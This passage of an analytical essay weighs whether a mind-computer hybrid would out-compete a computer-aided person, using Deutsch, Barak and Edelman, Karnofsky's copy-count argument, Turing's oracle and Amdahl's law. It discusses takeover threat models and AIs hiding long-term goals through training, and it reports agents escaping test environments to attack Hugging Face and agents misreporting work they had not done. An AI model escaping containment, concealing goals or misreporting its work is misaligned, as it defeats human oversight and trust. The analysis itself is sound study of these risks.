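David Deutsch comes to nearly the same conclusion as Hankins from the opposite view of the mind. He told Harris he thinks physical objects can process information in only one way, through the kind of computation that Charles Babbage and Alan Turing described. Any universal computer can do whatever any other can, given the right program and enough time and memory, and Deutsch counts the human brain as a universal computer. If he is right, an AI could differ from a person only in knowledge, speed and memory. People can acquire knowledge, and they can add speed and memory with the same technology that improves computers.

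He gave the example of an alien with an idea too large for a human brain. If the brain holds about 100 gigabytes and the idea takes up a terabyte, people could in principle extend their brains until the idea fitted. In the interview with Patel, he made a similar argument about any specialised part of the brain, such as one needed for feeling love. Someone born without it could have a device that computed which signals to send to the other parts of the brain, and the result would be indistinguishable from the original.

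Searle and Penrose would both reject this. But if Deutsch is right, the hybrid has no special faculty and is just a person with a good computer, so the conclusion that it has no advantage doesn't depend on minds being non-computational. Deutsch can accept that joining a mind to a computer gains a great deal, because he expects people to do it too. His argument does require that people get their implants in time.

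Harris doubted that people would have brain add-ons before machines got ahead of them. He thought building a superhuman AI might be easier than working out how the brain encodes information, and that people might even need such an AI to tell them how to connect themselves to it. By then it could have goals that conflicted with theirs. Harris also worried that machines thinking a million times faster than people would diverge from them within hours. Deutsch answered that machines that took years to get ahead would come before machines that could do it in minutes, and that by that stage people would have brain add-ons based on the same technology.

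That answer assumes that computers and implants will improve together, which is doubtful. Engineers can test a new chip without performing brain surgery. Patel, too, told Deutsch that he doubted people could expand the speed and memory of their brains so easily. Today's AI systems are already doing original mathematics, but nobody has an implant that makes them think faster. Deutsch could still be right about the long run, but a ten-year lead might give a machine enough time to achieve its aims.

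Extra memory may also fail to bring extra understanding. A mathematician could use a computer to check every line of a proof that was far too long to remember. The mathematician would then be sure that the theorem was true, but might have the proof's main idea only in combination with the computer, and so be unable to use it on another problem. An implant would have to make the proof available to the mathematician's own thinking as well as store it, and universality doesn't provide a way to build such an implant.

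When Harris pressed him, Deutsch agreed that no principle of computation prevents the bad outcome. He distinguished people's ability in principle to follow any explanation, which must hold, from what is available to them "if we play our cards right". This is a large concession, because the universality of computation supports the claim that people *could* catch up with any machine, but the equal-access premise requires them to have done so by the time it matters.

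Garfinkel and colleagues also parody Deutsch's argument by claiming that humans possess "universal largeness", since anyone can stand on a chair or put on a thick sweater, and no law of physics sets an upper limit. The parody is slightly unfair to Deutsch, because universality has a precise meaning for computers but not for size. But even if humans could in principle match a machine's abilities, the machine could still have an advantage now, just as a crane is taller than a person who could in principle become as tall.

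### Barak and Edelman's version, in which people have AI staff

Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who now also works on alignment at OpenAI, and Ben Edelman wrote *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accepted that AI would surpass people in many technical and creative fields. But they thought it misleading to imagine a battle between humans and AIs, because humans will have AIs too. They proposed imagining two firms instead, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. Their argument doesn't rely on any theory of the mind.

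Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over the next decade, calls for a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. World domination is also a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman say humans would lose control only if, in several key fields, the only powerful AIs were ones with long-term goals. Otherwise, people could match a dangerous AI by using AIs with short-term goals that are just as good at engineering, hacking or science.

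They doubt this condition because better information processing improves some predictions much more than others. Large computer models of the atmosphere are very useful for forecasting the weather days or weeks ahead. Further ahead, small uncertainties grow until the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. If business and politics are similar, superior information processing will help most with predictions moderately far ahead, and an AI engineer will outperform human engineers by much more than an AI chief executive will outperform human ones.

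As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above and mayors about 0.6. If rapid information processing were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers. The executives earned about three times as much as the doctors, so companies had good reason to choose them carefully, though the companies could conceivably be wrong not to hire cleverer people.

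Critics replied that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies also select executives for charm, stamina and connections, which lowers their average test score even if a higher score would help every executive. The Swedish figures also cover only the human range, so they aren't evidence of what would happen if someone were as far above the best executive as that executive is above a child.

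The analogy with weather also drew criticism, because weather fluctuates within fairly stable limits, while wealth and technology have grown for centuries. A planner who accumulates both can do well without forecasting every turn. Barak answered that a simple rule captures the predictable growth and the rest is noise, so a more sophisticated planner would still gain little. This seems a reasonable answer about planning, since any financier can think of the strategy "get rich and wait for an opportunity." But an AI could follow the same strategy and gain an advantage by carrying out the individual steps better, for example breaking into computers. Barak and Edelman then have to argue that people's short-term AIs would be equally good at defending them.

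The argument depends on whether people can tell their AIs what to do. One critic imagined people with short-term AIs in a cyberwar against an AI with long-term goals, and asked how the people would specify "prevent hacking" as a task. Barak replied that hacking is well defined, since anyone can check whether a piece of code breaks into a system. The critic conceded that the example was poor but maintained the point. A proof that software is secure may assume that the hardware behaves perfectly, and nobody has a comparable test for whether defences against a biological attack will work. The AI with the long-term goal would know what its short-term tasks were for, the same advantage Grace attributed to agents over tools.

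Barak and Edelman give a partial answer by comparing an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser explains each recommendation in terms that people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive follows a strategy more like a queen sacrifice in chess, which may have no explanation except an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The company's board would have to trust it blindly. They think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be worthwhile. They also point out that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, though it took generations of scientists to discover. So if an AI can find a good plan and explain it, people can often use the plan themselves.

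The argument also requires that the AIs people use don't develop long-term goals. Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on short tasks will reliably develop a long-term goal only if pursuing it improves performance on those tasks. GPT-3, an early language model, was trained to predict one word at a time. If it had aimed to make whole texts as predictable as possible, it could have started repeating "blah", making a few bad predictions at first so that many later ones would be easy, but it didn't. Critics replied that a system might acquire a long-term goal by accident, then perform well in training so that people would deploy it with the goal intact. The "blah" example doesn't exclude this, because such a system would look just like one that aimed only to predict the next word.

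Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* cites the unit-distance result as clear evidence that a model can conceive and carry out long-term plans. This weakens the argument he and Edelman made in 2022 less than it might seem. By their definition, even a very long proof is a short-term product, because mathematicians can check it as soon as it is finished. Such a proof doesn't show how well the same model would run a company for ten years.

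### Whether people would have the same computers

The arguments of Hankins, Deutsch, and Barak and Edelman all depend on people having machines about as good as the ones they face. AI Impacts gives an economic reason to expect this. The owners of a system somewhat cleverer than a person will usually sell its work, just as most households sell their labour instead of building up a private stock of inventions, so its discoveries become available to everyone who can pay. This reasoning is more persuasive for a system that needs the rest of the economy than for one that could already do without it.

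Computers equal to the hybrid's might not be enough to protect people. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Barak argued that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, with its present weapons, might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He thinks humanity could likewise survive a hostile superintelligence as long as the AIs defending people have much more computing power than the AIs attacking them. One commenter objected that superintelligent AIs would develop many lethal technologies within a few years, and that the defenders would have to stop every one of them. Barak replied that he was not saying safety was guaranteed, only that people should be able to contain hostile AIs that they completely outmatched. The commenter answered that a defence can be physically possible but still out of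 reach, as deflecting an asteroid with a few years' warning would have been for people in 1825.

He has since become more worried about how people will share computing power. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he warns that a few people with access to the most advanced models might gain strong advantages over the majority who lack it. This could happen without any machine rebelling. In his scenario, public anger over lost jobs slows the construction of data centres, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients. Then terrorists use AI in an attack, and the government restricts new models to the laboratories and national security work. The financier would be left with an older model. The hybrid would be ahead without seizing anything, as long as it belonged to one of the organisations that still had the best computers.

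## The argument that computing power alone would give it one

Hankins asked what rebellious machines would be better at than people. His opponents can answer that a machine doesn't have to be better at anything, as long as it can do what people do much faster or in many more places at once. A bidder no shrewder than the financier may well win the shipping company if it can study every shareholder's history in a morning.

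In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms a superhuman mind could take. According to the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, he defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and much better, in the way that people think better than other animals.

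Only a quality superintelligence would have to understand more than people can. The hybrid's intentional faculty is merely human-like, so an argument from computing power alone has to rely on speed and numbers. But according to the summary of the book in *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier session of Katja Grace's reading group, Bostrom thought each form could eventually lead to the others. For example, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a cleverer one.

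*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives a more detailed list of advantages, grouped under hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and freedom from human handicaps such as bias. The list covers minds that are programs. If the sceptics are right, the hybrid's intentional faculty is not a program, so the hybrid may lack some of these advantages. It might also have human biases, because that faculty is human-like.

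### Speed

Harris worried about artificial minds that were no cleverer than people but thought a million times as fast. In one week, such a mind would do a million weeks of thinking, or about 19,000 years, which Harris rounded to 20,000. He compared these minds to teenagers who had all that time to scheme before their parents next checked on them.

Deutsch thought that as long as the teenagers were only a few years ahead, people could adopt their better ideas and argue them out of their worse ones. But at a million times human speed, the teenagers would be a year ahead after 32 seconds and five years ahead in under three minutes, which would leave people little time to argue with them. Deutsch's reply is stronger if speeds rise gradually, as he expected.

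Much smaller differences in speed could matter too. Sotala notes that a mind 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month every year, and concludes that it would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. That seems right over a long series of contests, but an extra month a year wouldn't decide every takeover bid.

A computer speeds up a human's calculations but not their judgement. The financier's computer can value the fleet as quickly as the hybrid's can, but the financier still reads the valuation and decides what to do at the speed of a brain. Bostrom calculates that electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons. If judgement could run on such components, the financier's own judgement would be by far the slowest step in the team's work.

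If the sceptics are right that wanting and understanding don't come from running a program, a faster processor doesn't by itself speed them up. This is a better reason for Hankins's doubts about speed than the spreadsheets were. A hybrid whose intentional faculty was living tissue might take as long as the financier to work out why the founder's family refused to sell, even if its valuations took a microsecond. In a week it would then do Harris's 19,000 years of calculation but only a week's worth of judgement, and the financier could use a computer for the calculation.

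However, the premise doesn't imply that the faculty has to be slow. Penrose and Fitch both think it depends on some physical process, and engineers might learn to speed that process up. Neurons are slow because of their chemistry, and none of the arguments about meaning implies that understanding has to happen at that pace. But speeding up the faculty would take an advance in physics or biology rather than a bigger computer.

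### Copying

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the moral status of software minds, describes quick and exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software, provided that hardware is available. Sotala notes that human workers take nine months of gestation and then two or three decades of upbringing to produce. Copying could also eliminate tiredness, because the owner of a digital mind could save it while it was rested and keen, run it until it got tired, and then replace it with the saved version.

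Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that such copies could defeat humanity by numbers alone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that an AI is not superintelligent and can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumes that training it takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each.

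That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, even if none of them understood anything better than a capable person does.

Karnofsky offers the estimate as a simplified example, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and on the assumption that such AI arrives around 2036. The result is very sensitive to its inputs. If training took only 10²⁶ operations and each copy still needed the same computing power to run, there would be about 30,000 copies, the workforce of one large company. Still, Karnofsky's figure is not outlandish. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used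 to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would be equivalent to at least tens of millions of human workers.

It is less clear that the hybrid would benefit. The financier can't be in two places at once, but can rent as many copies of a program as the hybrid can. If programs without real understanding can do a remote worker's job, both can rent a million of them. If they can't, the hybrid needs copies of its intentional faculty, and copying a file won't produce those. Engineers would have to build each one, and perhaps educate it as well. They might still do this much faster than people can raise children, but not fast enough to make several hundred million minds in an afternoon.

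Karnofsky's argument is therefore more worrying if the sceptics are wrong about the mind, or if Searle is right that a program could do everything a person does without understanding any of it. In either case the danger would come from ordinary computers, and nobody would need to build a hybrid.

### Whether more minds achieve more

Speed also helps more than extra workers when work is hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one.

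In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that science hardly benefits from extra people. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. He blamed organisation, since researchers can't read or even notice most of their colleagues' work. Another participant, who had worked on graphene (sheets of carbon one atom thick), thought the problems had simply become harder. Early experiments involved attaching a few wires to a flake, but a publishable one now required a stack of flawless layers in exact positions. He also doubted that cutting science back to its size in 1700 would leave progress unchanged, as the first participant's argument seems to imply.

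Whichever explanation is right, several hundred million extra scientists would probably not make discoveries several hundred million times as fast as one. This weakens the prediction that the copies would invent new weapons more than the prediction that they would search the world's software for flaws, because a million searchers can each take a different program.

### Coordination among copies

Large groups also lose time coordinating. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them. The financier has to brief lawyers, brokers and analysts, who have their own careers to think about. Copies of a digital mind might share memories directly and, being duplicates, have the same goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, told Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran a few models in a million copies, about ten minds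 would in effect decide almost everything.

Programs can already coordinate on a large scale. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of their test environments and used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had directed them to do so. In September, about ten thousand agents worked together for 88 hours on a proof about fluid flow.

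The more the hybrid's desires resemble human ones, the less it can rely on its copies to co-operate. The financier wants to own the shipping company personally. An exact copy of the financier would also want to own it personally, so the two would be rivals. Sotala similarly suggests that uploads, which are human minds transferred to computers, might co-operate no better than people do now, in which case copying could be a disadvantage. A program that aimed only at a certain state of the world, no matter who brought it about, would not have this problem.

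Identical copies would also have the same blind spots. *AI risk*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests training each copy differently and linking them into a "super-committee" with the equivalents of Edison, Einstein, Caesar and Napoleon. That would add variety, but copies with different training might develop different goals, and the committee might not stay united.

### Access to its own workings

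A digital mind that can read its own source code can change how it thinks. Sotala describes how it might make thousands of altered copies of itself, test them over a long period and delete the ones that were no better. Better software can improve performance more than better hardware. On one production-planning benchmark, performance rose 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms.

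People can't rewrite their brains in this way. But if the hybrid's intentional faculty is not a program, it has no source code to rewrite either. The hybrid could improve the programs on its computer, but the financier could install the same improvements.

The financier would find it harder to match the direct connection between the faculty and the computer. Sotala discusses a "codic cortex", a sense for program code proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. People see a blue object as blue in yellow or red light without working it out, and a codic cortex would similarly recognise two differently written programs as the same calculation. A hybrid with such a sense for contracts might notice at a glance that two of the shipping company's loan agreements imposed the same obligations.

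The financier's software could report this too, but the financier would have to think to ask and then read the answer. That would take an afternoon for forty contracts, but with ten thousand the financier would have to trust the software to select what mattered, and might never learn what it had left out. This advantage is speculative, since nobody knows how to build such a sense, but the hybrid would keep it even if the financier had an equally good computer and the hybrid's judgement was no faster than a person's.

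### Waiting for experiments

A machine that thought faster than humans would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The psychologist Steven Pinker told Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that nobody can deduce whether a treatment works and that someone has to run a trial, which takes time. Deutsch agreed, adding that a machine would need to do science to improve its own hardware, and that thinking faster would not make its experiments instantaneous. He therefore considered runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario.

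For Harris's teenagers, a one-year clinical trial would feel like a million years. Suppose a person needs two years to develop a new drug, one to think and one to run the trial. A mind that did the thinking in 32 seconds would still need a year for the trial, so it would finish only about twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, can be used to calculate this kind of limit. In the takeover bid, the founder's family may take three weeks to answer a letter, however quickly the bidder thinks.

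These delays reduce the fast mind's lead but don't reverse it, because the financier has to wait for the same trials and the same letters. The fast mind could also choose better experiments, run many at once and get more out of published data. Pinker and Deutsch give a good reason to doubt that it would have new weapons within a week, but their argument doesn't apply to activities that need no laboratory, such as hacking into a bank, and some of the most dangerous activities are of this kind.

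### Diminishing returns to computation

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that more computation would often not help even a mind willing to wait. He accepts that it greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems. But most decisions concern people, markets, the weather and other systems whose future is uncertain however long anyone thinks. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could predict who will commit which crime and exactly when, because nobody has the data. Barak and Edelman made a similar point about long-range forecasts.

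Heylighen also argues that a machine could never eliminate every obstacle to its plans. Possible obstacles include hurricanes, termites, software bugs and burrowing rodents, and the ways of dealing with them would interact. Evaluating all the combinations would be physically impossible, even for a computer that used every particle in the universe.

This proves less than he suggests. As in Dennett's chess example, a machine can be very good at a task without examining every possibility. To have an advantage, the hybrid would only have to deal with obstacles better than the financier does, and the financier can't list them all either. The argument from uncertainty is stronger, but a slightly better forecast can still be worth a great deal to someone who makes ten thousand trades.

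Heylighen cites *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that AI does worse on open-ended problems. The study gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 for running the model for each paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and had responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. They also stopped with more than half of the money unspent.

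Two papers are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues did not set out to measure how results change with the budget, as a test of diminishing returns would. The unspent money does suggest that a larger budget wouldn't have helped these agents much. They mainly lacked the judgement to tell whether they had answered the question, as the sceptics would expect of a computer without real understanding. But the hybrid is assumed to have human-like understanding, so the result is better evidence that this understanding would be useful than that computing power would be useless to a machine that had it.

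Later results are mixed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents attempt 15 open problems, nearly all from scientists with ties to American national laboratories. The agents had no time limit, but none of their 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because they described work that the agents hadn't done or gave numbers that didn't match their own records. This supports Heylighen, although the test was strict and no human researchers took it. Newer models may do better. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 problems and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on six, but GPT-6 Astra was also the grader. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and completed five papers. AI reviewers rated these at around workshop level and low on novelty.

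Gusev and Bernal Neira had a very different experience when they gave groups of agents a field to work in and told them to make progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, enough that the two researchers would need at least several months to review them. They found no major error in the part they had checked. In a sixth area, the agents could only propose laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet run. Pinker and Deutsch would predict roughly this pattern, and it suggests that returns to computation remain high in theoretical work well outside pure mathematics. Heylighen's claim holds up better for deciding which questions are worth asking.

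A financier aided by a computer can't act on ten thousand analyses without either reading them or trusting them. A hybrid that understood things no faster than a person would have the same backlog of analyses to read. One that understood faster could clear it, so the value of its computer would depend a great deal on the speed of its intentional faculty.

### From a possible lead to a decisive one

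It is easy to imagine how speed, numbers and direct access could put the hybrid ahead of any one financier. For a decisive advantage, it would have to get far enough ahead to defeat everyone else combined before they caught up. Karnofsky's argument for such an advantage assumes that AI systems all over the world co-operate against people. When critics object that many companies and governments will have AI, so none can dominate, he replies that only the total strength of AIs compared with humans matters. Owning the AIs they rely on would not protect people if those AIs turned against them.

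A lone hybrid would begin in a much weaker position. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies if it hijacked about 350,000 computers, as many as the largest criminal networks of the time had, and if each computer were a hundred times as powerful as in 2012. To reach Karnofsky's 300 million, that population would have to double between 14 and 15 times. This would take a little over a year if it doubled every month. If it doubled every year, it would take more than 14 years, and most of its rivals would have replaced their computers several times by then.

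Sotala also describes how growth could accelerate. Fast minds design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation sooner, until they reach some bottleneck such as the time it takes to build the machines. Karnofsky expects people to see some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have them too and still break out quickly once the rebels see a chance of winning.

But the hybrid's rivals would be growing too. Gusev and Bernal Neira used models that were available to anyone, and they think no single company or institution can control how fast such work spreads. So other people might be able to copy what the hybrid was doing with a year's warning, as long as their own machines still followed instructions.

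## Formal models of the hybrid

How the hybrid would fare against the financier depends on which problems each could ever solve and how long each would take. Computer scientists have a simple model for each question. Alan Turing's 1939 oracle machine is a computer that can consult a source of answers no program could replace. Amdahl's law, from the 1960s, gives the maximum speed-up for a job when part of it can't be made faster.

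### A computer that consults an oracle

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing supposed that mathematicians had some unspecified means of answering certain questions about whole numbers, "a kind of oracle as it were". Each question is whether a simple rule of calculation gives zero for infinitely many numbers. For example, if the rule gives zero exactly when a number and the number two above it are both prime, the oracle's answer would settle whether there are infinitely many such pairs. No program can answer every question of this kind, so Turing specified that the oracle "cannot be a machine". A program may still answer particular ones. Turing showed that these questions include whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is true.

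The rest of the machine is an ordinary computer. It follows a fixed table of instructions until it reaches a special state with a question for the oracle written in its memory. The oracle's yes or no answer determines which of two states the computer enters next, and the computer then resumes following its table.

The hybrid's intentional faculty can take the oracle's place. While planning the takeover bid, the hybrid's program might reach a step that depends on whether the founder's family would resent an early approach. The faculty supplies the answer, and the program continues.

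Assuming the hybrid's faculty is no better than a person's, the financier would give the same answers to the same questions. The financier could therefore run the hybrid's program on an equally powerful computer, type an answer whenever the program reached a question for the faculty, and get the same result. If there are *n* questions, and each takes *c* seconds longer through a screen than inside the hybrid, the financier finishes *nc* seconds later. If the delay is 30 seconds a question, 1,000 questions add about eight hours and a million add almost a year.

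It follows that the hybrid can't solve any problem that the aided human can't solve eventually, which is part of what Hankins wanted to show. But the result is weak because it ignores time. Someone with a pencil, unlimited paper and millions of years could work through the same program by hand. By this standard even the unaided human is the hybrid's equal, although the hybrid's speed clearly gives it an advantage.

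Turing also proved that no machine with an oracle can work out, for every machine with the same oracle, whether that machine will go on printing figures forever. The proof is much like the one about the checker and program D. If the hybrid's faculty worked like Turing's oracle, there would still be questions that neither the hybrid nor the financier could answer.

### What the oracle model assumes about the faculty

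Turing introduced the oracle as a mathematical concept. *Alan Turing* mentions that one can also relate it to human cognition, as the intuition by which people see that a Gödel statement is true. But the oracle is always right, whereas Turing wrote later in the paper that introduced the oracle that intuitive judgements are often, though by no means always, correct.

Occasional mistakes add up in a long program. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates that if each step of a 100-step process independently goes right 99% of the time, the whole process will go right only 37% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a hybrid that relies on 100 judgements in a row, and a faster computer wouldn't make the judgements more reliable. Fallible judges may also disagree, so the financier could run the hybrid's program and get a different result, better or worse.

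The oracle also has no wishes. It only answers questions, and the table of instructions determines when the computer consults it. Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity, where ingenuity is skill in arranging the steps of an argument. He noted that patience can replace ingenuity, since a machine can search through every possible proof until it finds the one it needs. But he said in a footnote that he was leaving out "that most important faculty" of distinguishing interesting topics from others.

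This omission matters because the sceptics think the intentional faculty is largely a capacity for wanting and planning. In the hybrid, that faculty would have to help write the table of instructions as well as answer the questions. A financier who ran the hybrid's program would be carrying out the hybrid's plan, which might end with the hybrid owning the company. To pursue a rival plan equally well, the financier would need an equally good program, and the model doesn't guarantee that the financier could write one.

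The model's most disputed assumption is that the faculty gives answers that no program could. Penrose thinks human insight does this, but Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no physical device can. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics underlies everything. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although this may take exponentially longer. An ordinary computer with enough time could therefore calculate anything that a physical process can. This conclusion, called the physical Church–Turing thesis, isn't a theorem, and Penrose would reject the first premise because he expects new physics.

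If Fox is right, either the hybrid's faculty isn't physical or some program could give the same answers. In the second case, the computer without the faculty could also solve everything the hybrid could, as Searle would accept. The faculty might still save a great deal of time. Fox notes that quantum computers can't calculate anything that ordinary ones can't, but they can factor large numbers efficiently. On any of these views except Penrose's, the difference between the parties is how long they take, and the oracle model doesn't help compare those times.

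### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued against the idea that connecting many processors was the way to make computers faster. About 40% of the instructions computers carried out were "housekeeping", such as organising data, and Amdahl (1967) thought that these had to run in sequence. A special-purpose design might halve the housekeeping but would probably not cut it to a third. Even then, the whole job could run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors were added.

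Amdahl's paper has no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that now carries his name. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, a share *s* of it can't go any faster, and the rest goes *k* times as fast as before. The job now takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, so

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches, but never exceeds, 1/*s*. For the hybrid, *s* is the share of a job that needs the intentional faculty, which for now works at human speed, and *k* is how much faster the computer does everything else.

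The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made an early attempt to find out how large *s* might be. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on "getting into a position to think". He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

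If a computer had done all this preparation instantly, *s* would have been 0.15 and Licklider could have worked at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast. A computer that did the preparation ten times as fast as he did would have made him 4.3 times as fast. The 85% figure is rough. Licklider was his own only subject, which he knew was an inadequate sample, and he soon found that his main activity was keeping records. He had also spent hours telling an assistant how to plot graphs, and a computer would have needed instructions too.

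Gustafson objected to the law because it assumes that people use a faster machine to do the same job. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics problems on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to be done in sequence, so the law predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. They achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000 on all three by making the problems larger, because the processors could share nearly all of the added work.

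Licklider similarly admitted that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take. With a better computer he would have attempted different things, so a speed-up of 6.7 might understate what he gained. In the takeover bid, the financier would try a million forecasts or look at other shipping companies, rather than just value the same ships under the same forecasts in less time. The hybrid would do the same, so allowing for this raises both sides' speed-ups and doesn't obviously change the gap between them.

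### Adding the interface

Amdahl's law leaves out the time the aided human loses at the screen and keyboard. In Licklider's extreme example, a commander tries to use a 1950s computer to direct a battle. The commander formulates the problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes five minutes to prepare the program and 47 seconds to run it, then prints twenty feet of numbers. A computer a thousand times as fast would have saved less than six minutes.

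Let *h* be this interface time, as a share of the time the job would take an unaided human. With a very fast computer, the hybrid takes *s* and the aided human takes *s* + *h*, so the hybrid is faster by a factor of (*s* + *h*)/*s* = 1 + *h*/*s*.

Suppose *s* is 0.05 and *h* is 0.20. A job that takes an unaided human 100 days then takes the aided human 25 days and the hybrid five. The hybrid is 20 times as fast as the unaided human and five times as fast as the aided one. Its lead over the aided human comes entirely from skipping the interface, and giving both faster computers wouldn't widen that lead, because *k* has dropped out of the formula.

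The hybrid could have a much larger lead if engineers can copy the faculty. With 100 copies and work that divides perfectly between them, the hybrid would take 0.05 days instead of five, and its lead over the aided human would grow from a factor of five to a factor of 500. A single faculty working 100 times as fast would give the same result, even if the work couldn't be divided. The table shows how the lead changes with the assumptions. Every row assumes the same 100-day job and, unless the row lists a different speed, a computer so fast that its own time is negligible.

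| Assumptions | Hybrid (days) | Aided human (days) | Hybrid's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 25 | 5 times |
| Computer only 10 times as fast as a person | 14.5 | 34.5 | 2.4 times |
| Interface cost falls from 20 days to 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Both also wait 15 days for outside events | 20 | 40 | 2 times |
| 100 copies, work divides perfectly | 0.05 | 25 | 500 times |
| 100 copies, a tenth of the judgement must happen in sequence | 0.55 | 25 | 46 times |
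| 100 copies, half of it must happen in sequence | 2.5 | 25 | 10 times |
| 100 copies, interface cost of 5 days | 0.05 | 10 | 200 times |
| 100 copies, both also wait 15 days | 15.05 | 40 | 2.7 times |
| 100 copies against 100 aided people, work divides perfectly | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 times |

Waiting reduces the effect of copying the most. The 100 copies finish their thinking in about an hour, so nearly all of their 15.05 days is waiting. Moderate changes can also combine to reduce the hybrid's lead. If a tenth of the work must happen in sequence for both sides, the interface adds five days, and ten people work together, the hybrid with 100 copies leads by a factor of only 3.5.

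The last row of the table favors people, because 100 people rarely work 100 times as fast as one. Liang's model includes the time that colleagues spend agreeing on what to do and fitting their results together. In one example, which uses illustrative numbers, the fastest team for a large project has 100 members without AI, but only 18 if each member has agents that make them ten times as productive. The fastest team is smaller because each member produces much more work that the others have to fit with their own. The shortest possible completion time falls from 100 units to 55. The hybrid's copies would also have to fit their results together, though they might do it faster.

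The assumption that the hybrid avoids all interface time may also be wrong. People spend some of their time at a screen checking the computer for mistakes, and a direct connection wouldn't stop the hybrid's computer from making them. If ten of the financier's 20 interface days go on checks that the hybrid has to make too, the hybrid takes 15 days and is 1.7 times as fast as the financier rather than five times.

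Better AI would probably reduce the user's effort further. Licklider observed that people gave computers exact steps to follow but gave other people goals, which is much quicker. AI agents now accept goals too. In one of Liang's simulations, an agent can't predict what the user wants in 30% of decisions. The user's effort is 0.84 units per decision with a mediocre agent and 0.36 with a good one. In both cases, 0.30 units go to specifying the unpredictable decisions and the rest to checking and correcting the agent's work. A hybrid that needed only the 0.30 units would have a 2.8-fold advantage over a user with the mediocre agent and a 1.2-fold advantage over a user with the good one. Specifying a decision includes both making it and explaining it to the agent. The hybrid wouldn't need to explain it, so its advantage could be larger.

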